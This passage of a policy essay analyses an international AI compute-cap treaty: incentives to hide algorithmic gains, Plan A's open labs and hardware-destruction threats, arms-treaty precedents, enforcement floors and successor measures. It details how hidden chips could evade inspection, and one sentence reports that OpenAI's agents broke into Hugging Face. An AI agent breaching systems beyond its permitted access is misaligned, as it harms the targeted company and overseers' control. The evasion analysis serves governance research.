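A state can also defeat a falling cap without exceeding it. Suppose states A and B have each found a different method that cuts the required compute to a third, and using both methods cuts it to a ninth. Whenever a state reports a method, both states may use it and the technical body lowers the cap to match.

| What the states do | Cap (FLOP) | A's effective compute | B's effective compute |
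|---|---|---|---|
| Both report | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| A reports, B hides | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Both hide | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |

If states A and B each find a training method that is three times as efficient, each gets three times as much effective compute by hiding its method, whatever the other does. If both governments would rather both be at the limit than both be above it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. One threefold gain equals only about four months of recent frontier progress. But a state that hid a threefold gain every year for three years would have 27 times the intended effective compute, a lead of about a year.

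A state that reports a more efficient training method gives away a secret. If the cap falls in response to reports, the state also loses compute. The more the technical body relies on reports to set the cap, the more reason states have to hide their methods, and the worse its information becomes. Lowering the cap on a fixed schedule avoids this added loss of compute because a report doesn't change the next cut. Having inspectors read the code of monitored runs would also reduce the benefit of hiding a method, since a state could then use it secretly only in unmonitored runs or undeclared buildings.

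The parties could reward disclosure, for instance by letting a developer that reports an improvement keep part of the gain for a year. Suppose a developer reports a tenfold improvement, the cap falls tenfold for everyone else, and the developer may use twice the new cap. Reporting gives it a certain twofold advantage. Hiding the improvement gives it a tenfold advantage if nobody finds out and, in the simplest case, no advantage if somebody does. If these advantages are measured on a logarithmic scale, reporting is better when the chance of being caught is above 70%. A fine or a cash prize would lower that threshold, and paying whistleblowers would raise the chance of being caught. The reward also loosens the cap, so it can't be very generous.

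If Chinese and American researchers did joint research in the same laboratories, neither government would have a discovery to report or conceal, but both would know any new method the researchers found. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks what would keep such a deal stable once both governments had an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence that each could run undetected. Each government would have to be so convinced of the danger that it held back even knowing the other might not. That requires much stronger conviction than supporting a verified agreement does.

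### Plan A's open laboratories

Plan A's publication rule goes further than joint research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Under the plan, data centres used for research and training would publish their activity, including network designs and training methods, in live public logs. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but the connections between their chips would be so slow that training on them would be extremely inefficient.

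A company could hardly hide a discovery made on such a site. Kokotajlo prefers publication to visiting auditors because a company inspected once a month could hide work between visits, and a few officials may not recognise dangerous work presented as safety research, whereas rival companies would have the expertise and motive to point it out. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Publishing logs would not reveal ideas that researchers develop on paper or test on undeclared chips, and secret projects could use every published method.

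#### Destroying the new hardware

Plan A lets the stock of compute grow, so the gain from defecting grows too. It proposes that if the deal fails, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began and return to roughly the hardware they had at the start. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Kokotajlo expects that owners about to lose a site would destroy their own chips, which he considers less likely to start a world war than missiles fired at data centres near Washington.

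A treaty with a falling cap could adopt this provision. In the earlier table, destroying the hardware added over three years would cut the ratio of possible to permitted training from 360,000 to 23,000, the same as if the site had never grown. This would not reverse the gains from better algorithms, which can't be destroyed.

How much the provision matters depends on how much extra compute speeds up AI research. Forethought calculates that compute under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and cites the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On a Lawfare podcast recorded in August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that each tenfold increase makes it roughly three times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 by the plan's estimate and about five weeks by Kokotajlo's,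 which in either case leaves little time to detect a violation and respond.

Forethought mainly doubts whether anyone would carry out the threat, because a country that destroyed a cheater's data centres could expect to lose its own. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would discourage countries from punishing a cheater. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the plan's figures for 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but it would have a tenth as much if only the chips from before the deal survived. The parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both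 economies.

Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be enormous and thinks they should be, so that nobody uses the threat in a dispute over tariffs. He argues that other countries would let a defector proceed only if they had judged the danger to be fairly low after years of watching research done in the open. He admits that they could be wrong, and says his team's biggest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

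The threat is also too drastic for smaller disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan makes compute visible and leaves each side able to destroy the other's, but has no procedure for reaching decisions. Kokotajlo gives an example in which a Chinese company starts research that Washington considers dangerous and Beijing does not. Washington protests and perhaps imposes tariffs. Parties to a falling cap would have a dispute of that size whenever they disagreed about g, and neither would destroy its own economy over whether the next cut should be threefold or sixfold.

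The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. The 80,000 Hours summary puts their odds for it or something like it at 5–20%. Lawfare's host said Kokotajlo had recently raised his figure from 15% to 18%, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this. He told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seems unlikely and that total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. He puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan in place.

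### Two arms treaties under strain

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits, so the treaty included an "escalator clause" that let any of the three raise its own limit if it believed that new ships built by a country outside the limits threatened its security. It had to tell the other two first, and they could then raise their limits in proportion.

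The clause gave a worried government a way to respond without leaving the treaty. Parties to a compute cap might want the same protection against a country that stays outside and trains without limits. But the clause could only raise the limits, and one outsider's building programme could raise them for everyone. It also did nothing for a member that disliked its share. Japan wanted equality with the other two navies and walked out of the talks on a successor treaty in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

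A state can balance a rival's cruisers by building more of its own, but a second AI that nobody can control would not protect it from the first. An escalator clause for compute would therefore make sense only for dangers that a state can counter with a better model of its own, such as cyberattacks. Naval powers also had years to watch a rival build a ship, whereas by the third year in the earlier table, a large data centre could train the forbidden model in less than a day.

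New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Astral Codex Ten cites the treaty's expiry in 2026 as a reason to doubt a long freeze, but Russia's suspension of it in 2023 is more useful for judging a falling cap. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits, which it could do because they were fixed. If a compute treaty lost its inspections and data, the technical body could no longer estimate algorithmic progress. States could then keep to the last agreed cap and still train more capable models every month as algorithms improved. Only a schedule that kept lowering the cap without new measurements would continue to restrain states that complied.

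The comparison with New START understates both a government's reasons to hold back and its incentive to leave a treaty first. Kokotajlo points out that a country's AI might turn on it, whereas its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to, so a government that believes this has a reason to hold back even without a treaty. But neither side had much to gain by racing to build warheads in the last months of New START, because a few hundred more would not have let it disarm the other. A state that expected to reach superintelligence within weeks of leaving a compute treaty would have far more to gain by leaving first.

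## When a falling cap can no longer be enforced

Even if every government stays in the treaty, the cap eventually falls to a level that inspectors cannot police. The enforcement floor is the lowest cap at which forbidden training still needs hardware that inspectors can find and monitor. Four quantities determine it:

F = n × s × u × T

Here n is the largest number of chips that can escape inspection, s is the peak speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed a developer achieves, and T is the longest time a run can last.

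Scher and colleagues would leave sixteen H100s unmonitored. Running at peak speed, these chips would need two years to reach the starting cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. In one year the chips can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so if T is a year, the floor is half the starting cap. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training older models starts below this floor, because sixteen H100s can exceed it in 73 days.

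MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen H100s. If the smallest cluster they could be sure of finding had 1,000 H100s, the lowest enforceable cap on a year-long run would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times the starting cap. A private group would struggle to buy and hide that many chips, but a government might manage it, so a cap that can be enforced against companies may not be enforceable against a state.

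### When one chip is enough

A single H100 at peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A cap that starts at C0 and falls by a factor of g each year reaches a given floor F after

t = ln(C0 / F) / ln g

years. At g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to one H100's yearly output after 3.2 years. At g = 60 it takes about ten months.

Chips rarely run at their peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation when they estimate training costs, and the lower rows of the table use the same figure. Halving the speed delays each date by the time it takes algorithms to become twice as efficient, which is 7.6 months at g = 3. The last two rows assume a consumer graphics card with a tenth of an H100's speed. The final row also assumes that new cards become 1.3 times as fast each year, based on the growth rate of chip performance per dollar in Barnett's catalogue of innovations.

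| Hardware running for one year | FLOP | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s, peak speed | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.6 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| One H100, peak speed | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.2 years | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| One H100, half speed | 1.6 × 10^22 | 3.8 years | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One consumer card, half speed | 1.6 × 10^21 | 5.9 years | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One consumer card, improving | 1.6 × 10^21 at signing | 4.7 years | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

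On these dates, somebody with that hardware could secretly match the best lawful model. Enforcement would have failed, but the result would not necessarily be catastrophic, because the treaty may have set its cap well below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP with the algorithms available at signing. After 8 years of algorithmic progress at g = 3, or 3.8 years at g = 10, one H100 running at half speed could train it in a year.

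The second date depends on which capability the parties want to prevent, and it is the same whatever starting cap they choose. If they started at 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^24, the falling cap would take 6.3 years longer to reach the floor at g = 3, but the dangerous model would still become trainable on one chip on the same date.

### The shrinking cluster

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett explains that lowering the cap for monitored data centres is not enough, because the compute needed for a dangerous model also comes within reach of unmonitored clusters. Governments therefore have to lower the permitted cluster size as well. To keep the two-year margin that a limit of sixteen H100s gave at the start, they would have to lower it at g = 3 to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. At g = 10, the limit would fall below two chips after one year.

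Barnett thinks governments probably could not control AI by controlling compute if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Spreading training over many small sites would make the cap unenforceable sooner, because clusters too small to monitor could together exceed it.

For now, a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes the early stages of monitoring much easier. But the small share held elsewhere could still include many chips. A million H100-equivalents outside the large centres, for example, would make 62,500 clusters of sixteen, or a million separate machines. As the cap fell, inspectors would eventually have to check offices, universities and homes as well as large data centres.

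Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a training method, whereas they can in principle recover chips they have lost track of, though he expects that to be difficult. He also sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows in advance what a new model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many, so governments may not realize they have lost control until after it has happened.

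### Would a small computer really be enough?

The table assumes that algorithms improve as quickly for small training runs as for large ones, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this. If algorithms improved 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small runs, the cap would take 7.7 years to fall to the amount of computation one H100 can do in a year at peak speed.

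The very small efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimate offer less protection than they seem to, because they are for training runs around 10^16 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 at half speed performs in ten months, they estimate large gains. If they are right, efficiency might improve too slowly for a consumer card to become dangerous any time soon, but someone with a few H100s would still benefit from most of the progress. Both studies also leave out distillation, which someone with a small cluster could use.

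#### Memory

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. The Chinchilla result implies that developers get the most from their compute with roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with N parameters then takes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, so an H100, with 80 gigabytes, can hold at most about 5 billion parameters. A balanced run for a model of that size takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed finishes in 35 days. If developers had to keep this balance, then at g = 3 the cap would fall to the level of a single H100 after 5.3 years instead of 3.2 years.

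Developers don't have to keep this balance between model size and training data. A developer could train the same 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which would occupy the chip for the whole year. The result would be worse than a larger model trained with the same compute, but better than the small model trained on the balanced amount of data. Developers can also store numbers in fewer bits, or move some of them to ordinary computer memory, which slows training. Limited memory therefore makes secret training less efficient but doesn't set a firm minimum.

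Governments could make more use of this limit by restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters, a proposal Barnett mentions. A balanced model at the starting cap of 10^24 FLOP would have about 91 billion parameters and need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, slightly more than sixteen H100s have. As the cap falls, the memory required falls only with its square root, so a memory limit would not have to shrink as quickly as a limit on chips.

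#### Data and time

Getting enough data would be only a weak obstacle for a secret developer. A trillion tokens of text take up a few terabytes, which fit on one hard disk, and large filtered datasets have already been published. The developer might still lack the best data, especially for reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate and check many attempts at a task.

Time is more restrictive, because a developer who starts a long run commits to methods that soon become outdated. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date and the developer can't change methods along the way. Starting T years earlier provides T times as much compute per year of running, but with algorithms that are less efficient by a factor of g^T. Effective compute is therefore proportional to

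T / g^T,

which is highest when T = 1 / ln g. The best length is 11 months at g = 3, 5 months at g = 10 and 3 months at g = 60. At g = 3, somebody with sixteen H100s and two years would do better to wait thirteen months and then train for eleven, which yields about 1.5 times the effective compute of starting at once.

Faster progress thus shortens useful runs and slightly lowers the enforcement floor. At g = 10, one H100 performs 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP in five months, and the cap takes 1.9 years to fall to that level instead of 1.5. Developers who can switch methods during a run would lose less by starting early.

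#### Running the model

Even if a secret group could train a dangerous model, it might need many more chips to do much harm with it. Barnett considers this possibility for systems that become more capable by working longer on each problem. If dangerous use takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

A small cluster of sixteen H100s could run at most roughly 800 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each producing 50 tokens a second. Such a model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the cluster could produce at most about 40,000 tokens a second at half speed. Moving data in and out of memory would probably reduce the number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that a frontier training cluster could run hundreds of thousands of copies, so a small secret group would have trouble automating AI research on the same scale.

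Other dangers need much less inference. One copy of an AI system might be enough to help somebody design a pathogen. In a study that Scher cites, producing a working cyberattack with AI cost about $24. Whether large-scale inference remains a useful safeguard depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent, and nobody has measured how much inference an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe.

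#### Models that already exist

Released weights could make the training cap irrelevant before it reaches the floor. Barnett puts the largest leading open models at about a terabyte, which would fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. He thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. People who have the weights don't need the training compute, so g doesn't affect when the cap becomes irrelevant in this way.

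This evidence is about model size, and the danger is still hypothetical. If states sign before anyone trains a dangerous model, the weights already in circulation should do limited harm, though their owners could secretly improve them through post-training. If states sign afterwards, one public release or undetected theft could make the cap ineffective from the first day. The possibility of a leak is a better reason to sign early than any of the one-chip dates, because lowering the cap later can't undo a leak.

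### The precedent of supercomputer controls

The United States faced a similar problem when it tried to keep powerful computers from foreign weapons programmes. It required export licences for machines above a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary computers became faster, the government repeatedly raised the threshold.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, proposed a method for setting the performance threshold for export controls on computers. They argued that controls make sense only if important military work needs powerful computers, hostile countries are able to do that work, and governments can control the machines. The last condition gives a "lower bound of controllability", the performance below which government and industry cannot effectively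 stop computers from spreading. This bound depends on how small the machines are, how many are made, how many companies sell them and how easily buyers can expand them.

Goodman and his co-authors put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also sought an upper limit, based on the least demanding military applications that still needed controllable machines. One group of these applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at 10,000. Faster machines were raising the lower bound, while better algorithms were gradually reducing the computing power each application needed. Once the lower bound reached an application's requirement, controls could no longer keep that application from a determined buyer.

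A compute cap has the same structure. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and better chips increase the compute available on hardware that inspectors can't control, until that hardware is enough for the model. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the export limits at least every twelve months because both levels were changing. The table shows how the US threshold changed, using dates and figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). From 1996 onwards, it gives the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

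| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling each year. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so some exceeded the 1996 civilian limit. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 MTOPS, the new threshold.

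Buyers could also combine machines. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, called the controls ineffective for this reason in its report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold for a single machine. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said people in countries such as China and India knew how to build them. Running them was harder because operators without a manufacturer's software had to do much of the work by hand.

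#### Did the hardware really escape control?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration said in 1998 that the Stanford group had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 report, found that China, Russia and similar countries could not freely buy such machines from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competition in those countries.

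These findings are compatible if American companies supplied much of the market themselves. In that case, some of the spread resulted from a decision to keep selling, and the government could have slowed it by accepting the economic cost. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that controllability is partly subjective. Treaty negotiators would also be tempted to declare hardware uncontrollable because controlling it was expensive.

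*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. As the hardware spread, the controls protected fewer and fewer applications. Few remained that were extremely important, likely to interest hostile countries and impossible to run without machines that could still be controlled.

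Inspections also became a burden. McLoughlin and Fergusson report a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers in January 2002, including some on machines no longer advanced enough to need export controls. Chinese authorities had also refused access to some advanced computers with possible military uses. The performance measure, MTOPS, became outdated, and the government replaced it in 2006. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explains that the old formula did not adequately distinguish ordinary machines from specialised supercomputers.

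In this precedent, American export officials could raise their threshold and accept that rivals would gain some military applications. Parties to a compute treaty meant to prevent an uncontrollable AI do not have that option. But they would find hardware easier to control, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, while the United States was trying to control computers in a market that produced millions of them. A treaty could limit those factories' production and so stop hardware capacity from rising. Algorithmic efficiency would still rise, and even at g = 3 it rises faster than the American thresholds did.

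### What could follow the cap

#### Watching smaller clusters

The parties could keep lowering the cluster limit, which would preserve the cap for as long as people tolerated the inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes methods that could make the inspections less intrusive. A chip could prove roughly where it is by responding to servers around the world. A secure processor beside the chip could check its work without revealing secrets, inside a casing that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. One version of this hardware might take less than two years to design and test, and owners could then fit it to existing chips.

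Another of their proposals is for inspectors to restrict the data flowing between groups of chips, leaving enough for answering users but too little for a large training run. This stops working when the parties would need it most, because it doesn't limit training on a single chip, which has no need to exchange data with others.

Enforcement intrudes much more on privacy as the limit falls. Inspectors may learn a company's secrets in a large data centre, but once they check personal computers, they could learn what ordinary people write, read and store. Even a system that reports only a machine's location would give governments a register of where people keep their computers. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them access through large data centres instead. This would avoid searching homes, but customers would have to do their private work on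 somebody else's monitored machines.

#### Slowing the research

Limits on research would postpone every date in the first table. If they block a share b of algorithmic progress, each waiting time with unchanged hardware is divided by 1 − b. At g = 3, blocking half would lengthen the wait until the one-H100 date from 3.2 to 6.3 years, and blocking 90% would lengthen it to about 32 years. No reduction in cluster size would add nearly as much time.

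Researchers would bear most of the burden, because officials would interview them, track their jobs and restrict what they could study and publish. These controls would intrude on far fewer people than inspecting every capable computer, though more deeply. They are probably the better option while human researchers make most of the discoveries, provided that officials can detect forbidden work.

#### Controlling use or capability

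If the parties can no longer prevent dangerous training, they could try to control what people do with the models. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. But if a dangerous model can run on a few chips, governments would still have to monitor every small cluster.

Controlling how models are used is more practical while their weights are still in only a few places. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights in a closely monitored data centre, where the operator could screen requests and refuse dangerous ones. Users would lose privacy, since screening exposes their questions and documents at least to an automated system. A government could also extend the refusals to political subjects. Researchers and businesses could no longer run or modify the restricted models themselves.

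Under a capability limit, inspectors could test declared models and ban any that crossed a dangerous level. This would not require access to everyone's conversations, but a secret developer would not submit a model for testing. Capability limits would therefore help to govern companies that obey the law, but would not replace a cap as protection against those that don't.

#### Buying a stated number of years

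The parties could instead accept that the cap will expire and decide in advance which capability it should keep out of reach. They would then calculate how long the treaty can hold, using the smallest cluster they expect to detect and a cautious value of g. For a capability that takes C_d FLOP with the algorithms available at signing, that time is ln(C_d / F) / ln g.

Suppose C_d is 10^26 FLOP and a government can secretly run 1,000 H100s at half speed for a year. F is then 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the parties have 1.7 years at g = 3 and about ten months at g = 10. If the most anyone can hide is sixteen H100s, they have 5.4 years at g = 3 and 2.6 at g = 10. How long they have depends as much on inspectors' ability to find hidden chips as on the rate of algorithmic progress.

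This approach spares ordinary computer owners the inspections that a permanently shrinking cluster limit would require. But the protection ends whether or not researchers have learned to make advanced AI safe. Governments that know the end date are also tempted to leave early, so the parties should agree at the start what will happen after that date. They should set the deadline for deciding on a successor well before the calculated date, in case the calculation is wrong.
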